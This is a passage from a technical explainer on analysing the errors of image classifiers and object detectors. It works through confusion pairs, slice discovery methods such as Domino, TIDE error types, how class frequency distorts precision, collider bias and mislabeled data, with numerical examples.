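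Kim and colleagues found that "flower" was a keyword for the ant images that an ImageNet classifier got wrong. The keyword is hard to understand without knowing that the classifier had labeled ants on flowers as bees.

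## What is gained by using the true and predicted classes together?

A confusion pair is a group of images with the same true class and the same predicted class, such as ants that the classifier labeled as bees. An analyst can compare these errors with correctly classified ants, correctly classified bees or both.

### Comparing the errors with both classes

In the opening example, the model classified 20 foxes as cats. It also recognized 20 foxes and 80 cats. Suppose the three sets look like this:

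| Share of images | Foxes classified as cats | Recognized foxes | Recognized cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| Curled up | 75% | 10% | 10% |
| Long muzzle visible | 90% | 90% | 5% |

Being indoors is a good candidate explanation for this mistake, because it is rare among the recognized foxes and as common among the errors as among real cats. Curling up may make a fox hard to recognize, but it is rare among the cats too, so it doesn't help explain why the model predicted "cat" rather than "dog". The muzzle was visible in most of the errors, and the model could have used it to rule out "cat".

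Neither of the larger groups shows all of this. If we leave the dogs aside, error among the images labeled fox is linked equally to being indoors and to curling up. Among the images predicted as cat, error is not linked to being indoors, because the foxes there are indoors as often as the cats.

### The winning margin

The same contrast works inside a network whose last layer is linear, so that each class score is a weighted sum as before. Let $r_j$ be the activation of unit $j$, and let $w_{p,j}$ and $w_{t,j}$ be its weights to the predicted and the true class. Leaving out the constants, the predicted class wins by

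$$s_p-s_t=\sum_j (w_{p,j}-w_{t,j})\,r_j .$$

For example, a network with only three units might label an image of an ant on a flower as a bee. The units' activations are 2, 1 and 3, their weights to "bee" are 0.5, 0.2 and 1.0, and their weights to "ant" are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2.

| Unit responds to | Activation | Adds to bee score | Adds to ant score | Adds to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
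| Antennae | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Flower | 3 | 3.0 | 0.6 | +2.4 |
| Total | | 4.2 | 3.4 | +0.8 |

The legs raised the "ant" score twice as much as the "bee" score and so narrowed the margin between them, but an explanation of the bee score alone would list the legs as the second most important reason for "bee". An explanation of the ant score alone would list the flower as weak evidence for "ant". Only the margin shows that the flower decided the prediction. If its activation had been below 2 instead of 3, "ant" would have won.

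Using both classes removes the weakness in Singla and Feizi's importance measure, where a sofa could rank high for "cat" while adding just as much to "dog". *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) explains text classifiers using the same property of linear layers, that the scores of two classes depend only on the weights of those two classes. However, the explanation covers only those two classes. If "wasp" had scored 4.0, weakening the flower could have changed the answer from "bee" to "wasp".

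In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) applied the idea to a ResNet-50 that often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. They extracted ten visual concepts for "beagle" with CRAFT's factorization and measured how much each contributed to the margin between the two breeds' scores. One concept that mattered only moderately for "beagle" in general strongly favored the foxhound. Another was important for "beagle" but mattered much less to this choice, because it raised both scores. When they compared beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks, a pair the model confuses less often, more of the same concepts clearly favored the beagle.

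They also tested the rankings by removing the top two concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This moved the margin in the predicted direction more than removing random concepts did. The advantage over ordinary single-class importance was clearest for concepts that favored the other class, where one would expect a single-class explanation to mislead.

The concepts came from "beagle" alone, so a feature specific to foxhounds might have no concept of its own. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a network that uses one set of concepts for all classes. The concepts' contributions to each class add up exactly to its score, so subtracting one class's contributions from another's gives the whole margin between their scores. But the network must be built from special layers, so an analyst can't apply the method to an already trained ResNet-50.

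### A million pairs and 50,000 images

The drawback of using pairs is that most of ImageNet's 999,000 pairs contain no images. A model with 80% accuracy makes 10,000 errors on the 50,000 validation images. Even if every error belonged to a different pair, about 99% of the pairs would be empty. No pair can contain more than 50 images, because each true class has only 50 in the validation set.

When a pair of true and predicted classes contains few images, it is easy to find features that those images share only by chance. Suppose a pair has five images and the analyst checks 2,048 independent features, each active in half of all images. About 64 of those features will be active in all five. With 20 images, the expected number falls to 0.002.

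Confusion pairs contain more images when there are fewer classes, but they can still be small. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, used two datasets of ten classes, each with at least 2,000 images per class. Their confusion pairs typically had fewer than 100 images because the models were more than 85% accurate. For each image in a pair, such as lakes classified as pasture in satellite pictures, they erased named concepts from the network's internal representation and looked for the smallest sets whose removal changed the prediction. They then counted how many images shared each set. Their definition doesn't require the new prediction to be correct, so a concept could count as an explanation for lake→pasture because removing it changed the prediction to "forest".

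One response to sparse data is to study only the pairs with the most errors. *Intervening in Black Box* (2025) counts the validation errors for each pair of classes and keeps the most confused pairs. Raw counts favor pairs whose true class is common. Normalized precision, discussed in the next section, is designed to correct this.

Another is to widen the group when a pair is too small. A tool for text classifiers, described in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), makes this easy. The user picks a predicted label and a true label, and the tool ranks features for that combination. Either label can also be "Any" or "Different", where "Different" means every class except the one chosen for the other label:

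| Predicted label | True label | Texts selected |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Sci/Tech | one confusion pair |
| Business | Different | all false alarms for Business |
| Business | Any | the prediction group for Business |
| Different | Business | all misses for Business |
| Any | Business | the label group for Business |
| Any | Different | all errors |

The tool's example has four news categories and therefore only 12 pairs, so an analyst could look through all of them.

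The margin formula is a third option, since it can be applied to a single image whether or not the model misclassified it. Visser and colleagues averaged their beagle–foxhound scores over images that the model had classified as beagles. This provides far more data than the confusion pair, but the result describes how the model usually separates the breeds, which may differ from why it confuses them.

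### Domino

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, let the data decide how finely to divide the errors. Their method looks for a **slice**, a subset of images that share an attribute, on which the model does badly. It turns each image into a CLIP embedding and then fits a mixture model, which assumes that every image comes from one of several hidden slices. Each slice has its own typical embeddings, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. For image $i$ with embedding $z_i$, true label $y_i$ and predicted class $\hat y_i$, the fit maximizes

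$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,\bigl[P(y_i\mid S_j)\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)\bigr]^{\gamma},$$

where $S_j$ is slice $j$. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the two classes count relative to what the image looks like.

Suppose an image of a fox that the model classified as a cat could belong to either of two equally large slices. Its embedding is 100 times as likely under slice A as under slice B. Slice A consists mostly of correctly classified foxes, so the label "fox" has a probability of 0.9 and the prediction "cat" a probability of 0.1. Slice B consists mostly of foxes classified as cats, so both probabilities are 0.9. With $\gamma=0$, the classes don't matter and A is favored 100 to 1. With $\gamma=1$, A is still favored 11 to 1. With $\gamma=10$, the value that Eyuboglu and colleagues used, B is favored about 35 million to 1. They advise lowering $\gamma$ if the images in a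 slice seem to have nothing in common and raising it if the slices contain too few errors.

Domino fits 25 slices and reports those in which the mix of true labels differs most from the mix of predictions. This rule would miss a slice with equal numbers of foxes classified as cats and cats classified as foxes. Every image in that slice is an error, but the two mixes are the same, so the slice would score zero. Such slices are less likely because the fit starts each slice with images almost entirely from one cell of the confusion matrix. Eyuboglu and colleagues chose this starting point after finding that starting from visual clusters produced slices that mixed false positives with correct predictions.

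They tested Domino in 1,235 settings: 984 with ordinary photographs, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with recordings of brain activity. In each one, they trained a classifier to do at least 10 percentage points worse on a known slice, then checked whether Domino found that slice. Some slices were rare in training, some broke a correlation that the classifier had learned, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found only 36% of the slices, but in 2022 that was 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method.

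### When the confusion matrix was enough

Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried a much simpler method that returns the cells of the confusion matrix as its slices. It did worse than Domino on photographs with rare or badly labeled slices, but better when the errors came from a spurious correlation.

The way the correlation slices were built helps explain this. One example is a classifier for collapsed lungs that relies on chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment. The slice consists of images where the drain misleads the model, which are collapsed lungs without a drain and normal lungs with one. If the model relies on the drain, you can tell from its predictions which images have one, so grouping the images by true label and prediction is close to grouping them by true label and drain.

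Suppose 400 of 500 patients with a collapsed lung have a drain. The model misses the collapsed lung in 10% of these patients and in 60% of the 100 without a drain. That makes 100 missed patients, 60 of whom have no drain. If you draw ten images at random from this cell of misses, about six will show a patient without a drain. Now suppose the weak spot is instead a rare type of collapsed lung that affects 20 of the 500 patients, with the same two miss rates. The model misses 12 patients with the rare type and 48 others, so only about two of ten random misses will show the rare type. Finding it requires a way to tell the misses apart, which the embeddings provide.

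The embeddings may even make correlation slices harder to find, because a cluster could form around body size or image quality and divide the patients without drains among several slices.

This result has limited uses. Most of the tests had only two classes, so there were four large cells instead of a million tiny ones. The score was the share of a slice's top ten images that belonged to the known slice. The analyst still has to notice what those images have in common, such as the missing drains, and the score doesn't test whether anyone can. Domino also suggests a description, and in 41% of the correlation settings with photographs, its top suggestion was the slice's name or a synonym.

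Later scores also depend on the test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, report that nine or ten of Domino's top ten images were right on two simple benchmarks, one pairing birds with backgrounds and the other pairing hair color with gender. On NICO++, a harder benchmark that pairs objects with contexts, about a quarter were right, compared with roughly two thirds for their own newer method.

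### Chest X-rays

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection*, extended Domino to X-rays that come with a written report and metadata, such as the direction of the view. This is the study, mentioned earlier, that compares each slice of errors with correctly classified images of the same class. To describe a slice, they score each word $t$ in the reports or metadata by

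$$DS(t)=\mu_{\text{err}}(t)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(t),$$

where the two terms are the word's average weight in the error slice and in the reference set. The weight is higher for words that are frequent in one text but rare in the others.

They planted faults in small classifiers and repeated each experiment 100 times with different samples. In one experiment, they trained a classifier for collapsed lungs on data where tubes and other devices were more common in patients without the condition. In another, only 2% of the training images of enlarged hearts showed the chest from the side. The table gives the average share of the top ten images that belonged to the planted group:

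| Information used for clustering | Misleading devices | Rare side view |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.567 | 0.621 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 |
| Metadata only | 0.538 | 0.909 |
| No clustering (all errors) | 0.472 | 0.301 |

The last row shows the share of all misclassified images that belonged to the planted group. The planted group made up 20% of the test images in both cases, but this share was much higher for the spurious correlation than for the rare view. Clustering by image then added about 10 percentage points for the correlation and 32 for the rare view. This fits the explanation above for why the confusion matrix did well on correlations.

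The scores are somewhat inflated, because Liu and colleagues reported the best of up to five slices, and picking it required knowing the planted group. The high score for metadata in the last column is expected, since the metadata record the direction of the view. A third experiment, with wrong training labels, gave less stable results.

In one further run with wrong labels, Liu and colleagues clustered only the misclassified images within each true class. Precision more than doubled for every kind of embedding except metadata alone. They had reduced every task to two classes, so all errors with the same true label also had the same predicted class, and each clustering covered a single confusion pair.

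A plausible reason for the improvement is that Domino has to fit correctly classified images as well as errors, and can lose a small group of errors among them. Without those images, the clusters only have to separate one kind of error from another. But removing them can also raise the planted group's share before any clustering, and one run can't show how much of the gain would recur. With more than two classes, clustering all the errors within a true class would again mix different wrong answers.

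### Errors that have only one class

In object detection, not every error has both a true and a predicted class. A detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and assigns each one a class. Researchers usually count a box as correct if it has the right class and an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. The IoU is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover.

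A car that the detector overlooks has a true label but no predicted class, so it appears only when errors are grouped by true label. If the detector draws a box labeled "car" on an empty stretch of road, that error appears only when errors are grouped by predicted class, because there is no true object. An analyst who uses only one of the groupings will miss one of these two errors.

The total numbers of misses and false alarms are also no longer equal. Adeniji, Obasi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, trained a detector to find parasites in blood samples. It found 2,080 of the 2,374 parasites in the test images and missed 294. Of the 4,059 boxes it drew, 1,979 were false alarms, nearly seven times the number of misses. The researchers kept even boxes with low confidence scores, which increases the number of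 false alarms.

Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, sort detection errors into six types. *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?* (2025), a study of underwater detectors, spells out which of them count as false alarms, misses or both:

| Error type | What happened | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | wrong class, IoU of at least 0.5 | yes | yes |
| Localization | right class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | yes | yes |
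| Both | wrong class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | yes | yes |
| Duplicate | second box for an object already found | yes | no |
| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every object | yes | no |
| Missed | no box accounts for the object | no | yes |

Only the classification row works like a confusion pair. Bolya and colleagues note that when a box has both the wrong class and a poor position, one can't be sure which object it corresponds to, so its true class is a guess.

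To compare error types, they correct all errors of one type and measure how much the detector's average precision improves. Average precision summarizes precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. They start from the original predictions each time, because an older tool that corrected the types one after another gave more weight to whichever type it corrected last. Swapping the order made background errors look much less important.

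Adeniji and colleagues used these types to test whether white blood cells were causing their detector's false alarms. This seemed likely because white blood cells are small, round and purple, like young malaria parasites. If they were the cause, a detector trained to find both should sometimes label a white blood cell as a parasite, but it never did, and 95% of its false alarms were on background. For the detector trained on parasites alone, false alarms were on average no closer to white blood cells than correct detections were. Adeniji and colleagues instead attribute the false alarms to stains, debris and possible young parasites that the annotators hadn't marked. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports unmarked objects in several standard datasets too, so some "background" errors may be correct detections.

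TIDE identifies the type of error but not which part of the detector failed. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) looked inside detectors and found that most of TIDE's localization errors came from the component that assigns classes. A misplaced box can therefore result from a confusion between classes, even though the predicted class is correct.

### Tools that put misses and false alarms together

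A method that starts from predicted boxes leaves out objects for which the detector predicted no box. Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, trained an estimator to predict what kind of error, if any, each box contains. Adding the detector's internal features improved the estimates for background, duplicate and localization errors in all 16 conditions, but improved those for classification errors in only two. One would expect this if a model's features often lack the evidence needed to choose the right class, which is also one possible reason for Barlow's weaker results in prediction groups.

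*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the true box for a missed object and the predicted box for a false alarm, since each has only that box. It describes each box by the object and its surroundings, then clusters misses and false alarms together. One cluster of a car detector's errors consisted of airport scenes. The automatically generated explanation was that the detector had mistaken trucks and airplanes for cars, and had missed cars hidden behind trucks or luggage carts. Searching misses and false alarms separately might not have revealed that both happened at airports, but the two faults probably need different remedies.

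The tool then adds correct detections that lie close to each cluster and calculates the cluster's precision and recall. An engineer who suspected that snow caused errors searched for snowy scenes and got five false alarms and eight misses, with a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which implies only three correct detections. These figures need some caution because the search begins with errors and adds only nearby successes, so it can leave out cars in the snow that the detector found easily. To test the suspicion, one would collect all the cars in snow, then count how many the detector found.

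GH-ESD, the method by Zhang and colleagues, starts from a list that includes both correct detections and errors. A language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. A second model, which can process images, scores how well each object or false alarm fits the condition. The method keeps a condition if errors become more common as the score rises. It measures this by the steepest slope found in any of several overlapping score ranges, which risks picking up chance patterns in small ranges. But a stricter version based on rank correlation did about equally well.

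The researchers tested the method on a benchmark they built from about 12,000 images and the errors of four detectors, with 21 slices that experts had defined. On average, 73% of GH-ESD's top ten results belonged to the right slice, compared with 63% for the best competing method. The benchmark is easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers removed errors that fit no slice by replacing all predictions outside the 21 slices with the true answers.

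GH-ESD did better on missed objects (79%) than on false alarms (64%), and the competing method showed the same gap. Missed bicycles are all bicycles, so the conditions can describe what they look like and what hides them. False alarms for "truck" are more varied, since they could be dumpsters, sheds or shadows. Such variety may also have made false alarms harder to explain in the ImageNet experiments.

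## How do class frequencies and selection change which features look responsible?

The false alarms for a class depend on which other images the test set contains. Adding images can therefore change a feature's link with error in a prediction group, even if the model stays the same. A feature that seemed to prevent errors can then seem to cause them.

### Cows on grass

Suppose a model's answers depend on whether there is grass in the picture:

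| | With grass | Without grass |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cows it classifies as "cow" | 95% | 60% |
| Share of other images it classifies as "cow" | 10% | 0.1% |

The test set has 900 cows on grass and 100 elsewhere. Among images whose true label is cow, the error rate is 5% on grass (45 misses) and 40% elsewhere (40 misses). An analyst would correctly conclude that the model is worse at recognizing cows that aren't on grass.

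The prediction group also depends on the images without cows. Of these, 8,000 have no grass, and the model classifies 8 of them as cows. Together with the 60 cows it recognizes off grass, that makes 68 images, of which 11.8% are errors. Now consider three versions of the test set that differ only in how many images show grass but no cow:

| Other images with grass | Recognized cows on grass | False alarms on grass | Error rate with grass | Error rate without grass |
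|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 855 | 30 | 3.4% | 11.8% |
| 1,000 | 855 | 100 | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| 3,000 | 855 | 300 | 26.0% | 11.8% |

With 300 such images, "cow" is wrong much less often on grass than elsewhere, so grass seems to prevent errors. With 1,000, grass makes almost no difference. With 3,000, "cow" is wrong more than twice as often on grass as elsewhere.

An automatic search might not report grass at all, even though the model is 100 times as likely to raise a false alarm on an image with grass as on one without. Barlow's thresholds were an error rate 10 percentage points above the base rate and 20% of the errors. In the label group, the cows without grass easily pass both, with an error rate of 40% against a base rate of 8.5% and almost half of the misses. In the prediction group, neither background passes in any of the three versions. More than 90% of the images in that group have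 grass, so the error rate on grass is always close to the base rate.

### Separating the model from the test set

Bayes' rule shows where the reversal comes from. For a background $f$, let $t_f$ be the share of cows that the model classifies as "cow", $u_f$ the share of other images that it classifies as "cow", and $p_f$ the share of all images with that background that show cows. Then the number of false alarms per correct "cow" answer is

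$$\frac{P(Y\ne \text{cow}\mid \hat Y=\text{cow},f)}{P(Y=\text{cow}\mid \hat Y=\text{cow},f)}=\frac{u_f}{t_f}\times\frac{1-p_f}{p_f}.$$

The ratio $u_f/t_f$ describes how the model responds to the two kinds of image. It is $0.10/0.95 = 0.105$ with grass and $0.001/0.60 = 0.0017$ without. If cows were equally common on both backgrounds, images with grass would produce 63 times as many false alarms per correct answer as images without it.

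The other ratio is the number of images without cows per image with a cow, which depends only on the test set. It is 80 for images without grass and 0.33, 1.1 or 3.3 for images with grass in the three versions. When there are few grassy images without cows, few false alarms can occur on grass, so grass looks protective. The two effects cancel at 1,140 such images, where the error rate is 11.8% on both backgrounds.

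Precision for a whole class depends on frequency in the same way. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give an example in which recall and the false-alarm rate stay constant, but precision is 88.9% when half of the cases belong to the class and 0.8% when one in a thousand does. Of the 22 measures they examine, 11 change with class frequency in this way.

### False alarms among all the images without cows

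Dividing the false alarms by the number of images that could have produced them corrects for this. The rate with grass is then 10% in every version (30 out of 300, 100 out of 1,000 and 300 out of 3,000), compared with 0.1% without grass (8 out of 8,000). Together with the label group for cow, these rates show that the classifier answers "cow" more often when there is grass in the picture, whether or not there is a cow.

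These rates also make the conclusion less sensitive to chance. A similar test set could easily have produced 4 or 12 false alarms without grass instead of 8. In the prediction group, the error rate without grass would then be 6% or 17%, so grass could look harmful or protective in the version with 1,000 images. The false-alarm rate without grass would be 0.05% or 0.15%, still far below 10%.

However, the 10% is an average over different kinds of images. Suppose the 1,000 grassy images are 200 sheep and 800 empty lawns, and the model classifies 40% of the sheep and 2.5% of the lawns as cows. With 800 sheep and 200 lawns, the same model's false-alarm rate would be 32.5%. Baygin and colleagues similarly limit their result to changes in how common the classes are, not other changes in the data. With enough images, the analyst can calculate a separate rate for each true class.

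### Normalized precision

Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012), in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, proposed a correction for comparing detectors across classes or kinds of object, such as large and small ones. Their test images contained 4,528 people and 244 cows. If a detector finds half of the objects in each class and raises 1,000 false alarms for each, its precision is 69% for people and 11% for cows.

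Ordinary precision at a confidence threshold $c$ is

$$P(c)=\frac{R(c)\,N_j}{R(c)\,N_j+F(c)},$$

where $R(c)$ is recall, $N_j$ is the number of objects in class $j$ and $F(c)$ is the number of false alarms. **Normalized precision** replaces $N_j$ with the same number for every class. They used 742.8, which is 15% of the number of images and close to the average class size. In the example with 1,000 false alarms, normalized precision is 27% for both people and cows.

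Normalization reversed the ranking of people and cows for one detector of the time. Average precision was 0.410 for people and 0.214 for cows before normalization, and 0.214 for people and 0.311 for cows afterward.

This version adjusts the number of objects but uses the false alarms as counted. It wouldn't have solved the problem with grass, where the number of *other* images varied. For classifiers that label whole images, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, fix both numbers:

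$$\text{normalized precision}=\frac{t\,\bar n_{\text{pos}}}{t\,\bar n_{\text{pos}}+u\,\bar n_{\text{neg}}},$$

where $t$ is recall, $u$ is the false-alarm rate, and $\bar n_{\text{pos}}$ and $\bar n_{\text{neg}}$ are the average numbers of images with and without the object across all classes. In the results of a 2012 competition, "person" fell from 2nd to 13th place among 20 classes. So many of the photographs contained people that even a random ranking scored well on that class.

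The same formula can compare backgrounds. If each background had as many images with cows as without, 9.5% of the "cow" answers on grass and 0.2% of those elsewhere would be wrong. If one image in 100 on each background showed a cow, the figures would be 91% and 14%. Grass has the higher percentage at either reference frequency because its false-alarm rate is higher relative to recall. Normalized precision is therefore useful for ranking features, but it doesn't estimate how often the model's answers are wrong in any particular place.

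### When the frequencies belong in the answer

Someone deciding whether to trust a "cow" answer needs the error rate at the class frequencies where they use the model. If a farmer's photographs resemble the version with 3,000 grassy images, 26% of the "cow" answers on grass will be wrong, and normalizing this to 9.5% would mislead the farmer. Grouping by predicted class is correct for this purpose, but the 26% is not a fixed property of the model. If one in 1,000 pictures taken above a meadow showed a cow, about one in 106 of the same model's "cow" answers would be right.

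Plevris (2024), in *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring*, warns engineers that even an accurate system for detecting damage in photographs of bridges and buildings can produce mostly false alerts, because damage is rare.

Class frequency can also change which model is preferable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calculates that if 1% of images are AI-generated, one detector of such images would have a precision of 57%, but an ensemble of several detectors would have 13%, because its false-alarm rate is 9.4 times as high.

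An example from finance shows how badly precision can transfer from one dataset to another. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, used a detector that scans market prices for reactions to economic announcements. They ran it on three sets of dates and checked its output against the official announcement records:

| Share of candidate dates with a real announcement | Precision |
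|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 82% | 91.0% |
| 10.5% | 18.3% |

Bayes' rule gives a precision of 17.7% on the remaining dates, using the recall for those dates and a false-alarm rate that the researchers derived mathematically from the detector's acceptance rule. Averaging the two higher precisions would have given 95.5%. The perfect score doesn't measure false alarms, because every date in that set had a real announcement.

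### Testing at the frequency found in use

*Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that searches satellite radar images for internal waves, which travel beneath the ocean surface. Experts check the images that the classifier flags. The researchers estimate that one image in 20 shows a wave, but they had tested the old classifier on equal numbers of images with and without waves. At the same threshold, its precision was 79.4% on the balanced test and 19.2% in use.

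Class frequency can explain nearly all of this drop. The balanced result implies a false-alarm rate of about 25%, which gives a precision of about 17% when one image in 20 shows a wave. Pinelo and colleagues point out that recalibrating the scores wouldn't help if recall has to stay the same, because it doesn't change how the model ranks the images.

They therefore propose reporting precision on a balanced test set, on a test set with the same class frequencies as in use, and after deployment. For their new classifier, these were 99.6%, 92.7% and 79.4%. The test set with realistic frequencies gave a closer estimate of precision after deployment than the balanced one, but still overestimated it.

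The remaining gap is larger than it looks. Waves made up 19% of the images that experts checked after deployment, because the service tends to send them images with high scores. At that frequency, the test set's recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 98%. The classifier also became worse at ranking images with waves above those without. The false-alarm rate had already risen from 0.34% to 1.0% in an earlier check on images that experts reviewed after the researchers fixed the test set.

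A test set for this model would also have to match how often grass appears without cows, as well as how often cows appear. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 images show cows, with the same backgrounds as before. The model's overall precision is about 96% if 300 of the other 9,000 images have grass, but about 75% if 3,000 do.

### Selection by the prediction

Choosing images by their predicted class can also create a link between features that were unrelated. In the "A or B" classifier, for example, every "yes" image without the background must contain the object. The cow model produces a weaker form of the same effect. Suppose a test set has 1,000 cows and 1,000 other images on each background, so grass gives no information about whether there is a cow:

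| Images classified as "cow" | With grass | Without grass |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 950 | 600 |
| Other images | 100 | 1 |

Among images classified as "cow", almost all those without a cow have grass. This is the collider bias described earlier, since the cow and the grass both influence the prediction used to select the images.

Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2018), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, derive the size of the bias. Let $q_{11}$ be the chance of a "cow" answer with both grass and a cow, $q_{10}$ with only grass, $q_{01}$ with only a cow, and $q_{00}$ with neither. The odds ratio compares the odds that an image shows a cow with and without grass. If grass and cows are unrelated, it is 1 before selection. Among the images classified as "cow", it becomes

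$$\frac{q_{11}\,q_{00}}{q_{10}\,q_{01}}=\frac{0.95\times0.001}{0.10\times0.60}\approx\frac{1}{63}.$$

Selection divides the odds ratio between grass and cows by the same factor, 63, even if the two were already related. Cows were much more common on grass in all three versions of the original test set, with odds ratios of 240, 72 and 24. In the prediction group, these fall to 3.8, 1.1 and 0.4. Grass goes from protective to nearly neutral to harmful because its original link with cows weakens, while the effect of selection stays the same.

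Selection leaves the odds ratio unchanged only if grass multiplies the chance of a "cow" answer by the same factor for cows and for other images. Here it multiplies that chance by 100 for other images but by only 1.6 for cows. Since the model already recognizes 60% of cows without grass, no feature could multiply the chance for cows by more than 1.7. A model with high recall will therefore usually show this negative bias for any feature that greatly increases its false alarms. The bias is positive if the feature mainly helps the model recognize real cows.

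Methods that score the importance of features can also produce collider bias. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a diabetes test in which blood glucose rises with both diabetes and a recent breakfast. In its equation, a patient without diabetes has an expected reading of 93 after eating 20 units of carbohydrate and 133 after eating 120 units. A reading of 133 therefore makes diabetes more likely if the patient ate the smaller breakfast. As a result, a standard importance score counts carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes, although the two are unrelated in the example. The paper's alternative calculates what would happen if someone set the glucose level directly, and it gives carbohydrates no importance. This requires knowing which variables cause which, and that generally can't be learned from the data alone.

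Xu and colleagues prove that audits of classifiers can avoid the bias by comparing cases with the same direct causes of the outcome, without holding constant anything the outcome affects. If the outcome is the model's answer, this is a reason to compare images with the same true class. But matching on true class alone isn't enough, because pose, lighting and other properties of the picture can also affect the answer.

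### Label groups are selected samples too

Grouping images by true label doesn't select them by the current model's prediction, but collecting and labeling them may already have introduced selection bias. *DISCO* (2025) notes that collider bias typically enters unnoticed through data collection.

Suppose annotators keep a picture only if they are sure that it shows a cow. They keep all 900 pictures taken on grass, because the surroundings help them identify the cow. Of the 100 pictures without grass, they keep the 60 clear ones that the model also recognizes, but only 5 of the 40 that it misses. Selection therefore lowers the error rate without grass from 40% to 7.7% (5 out of 65), close to the 5% rate on grass, so the remaining data barely show the model's difficulty with cows off grass.

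The distortion arises because the chance of keeping a picture depends on both its background and how hard it is to recognize. If the annotators had discarded half of the cows off grass at random, that chance would have depended on background alone, and about 40% of the rest would still be errors.

A formula in Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, gives the size of such a shift. If $E$ is 1 for an error and $S$ is 1 for an image that stays in the sample, then

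$$P(E=1\mid S=1)-P(E=1)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(E,S)}{P(S=1)}.$$

For the cows off grass, the covariance is −0.21 and 65% of the pictures remain, so the error rate falls by 32 percentage points. Pan and Pan edited a step in language models' written reasoning on arithmetic problems and checked whether the answer changed as it should. For GLM-5.3, keeping only the problems it had originally solved correctly raised the share of appropriate changes by 7.4 points. An analyst who studies only correctly classified images makes a similar selection.

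A model can affect which images enter its own label groups, as happens in the radar service. Experts mostly review images that the classifier scores highly, so waves with low scores are less likely to be labeled. Pinelo and colleagues found 34 labeled waves that every kind of model they tried had missed, but they treat this count as a lower bound because experts may never have seen others. If the unlabeled waves share a feature, a search of the label group will understate its link with misses or overlook it.

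To reduce this problem, the service could send experts a random sample of images. About one image in 20 shows a wave, so 1,000 random images would include around 50 with waves. That label group is small, but it would include waves to which the classifier gives low scores.

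## What happens when the true labels are wrong or ambiguous?

Suppose an annotator mislabels a photograph of a dog as "cat", and the model classifies it as a dog. The image then counts as a miss for cat and a false alarm for dog, although the model was right.

If the mislabeled images share a feature, a search for features linked with error can find it. In the opening example, the model classified 15 of the 100 images labeled "cat" as dogs. Suppose 5 of these 15 really are dogs, all on leashes. Another 5 images show real cats on leashes, and the model classifies one of them as a dog. Of the 85 dogs that the model classified correctly, 40 are on leashes.

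| | Error rate with leash | Error rate without leash |
|---|---|---|
| Cat's label group, original labels | 60% (6 of 10) | 15.6% (14 of 90) |
| Cat's label group, corrected labels | 20% (1 of 5) | 15.6% (14 of 90) |
| Dog's prediction group, original labels | 13.0% (6 of 46) | 29.7% (19 of 64) |
| Dog's prediction group, corrected labels | 2.2% (1 of 46) | 29.7% (19 of 64) |

With the original labels, the leash easily passes Barlow's thresholds in cat's label group, and an analyst would conclude that the model fails on cats on leashes, although it recognizes four of the five. In dog's prediction group, the same five images hide part of a real link, because "dog" predictions are even more reliable on leashed animals than they appear.

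A label error can also hide a mistake by the model. If the model had classified the mislabeled dog as a cat, the prediction would have counted as correct.

### Why the problem grows as models improve

Let $\ell$ be the share of images with wrong labels and $m$ the share that the model truly misclassifies. If no image is in both sets, the share of apparent errors that are really label errors is

$$\frac{\ell}{\ell+m}.$$

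If 3% of labels are wrong and the model misclassifies 20% of images, wrong labels account for about 13% of the apparent errors, or 3 / (3 + 20). If the model misclassifies only 3% of images, they account for half. This formula ignores images that are both mislabeled and misclassified. When the model gives the same wrong answer as the annotator, the image isn't counted as an error at all.

ImageNet classifiers often agree with wrong labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared classifiers with a human relabeling of the 50,000 validation images. According to the relabeling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. A ResNet-50 disagreed with the original label on about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those labels were wrong. That share would have been about 44% if the ResNet-50 had disagreed with every wrong label. The typical classifier disagreed with only about half of the wrong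 labels, probably in part because its training labels contained similar mistakes.

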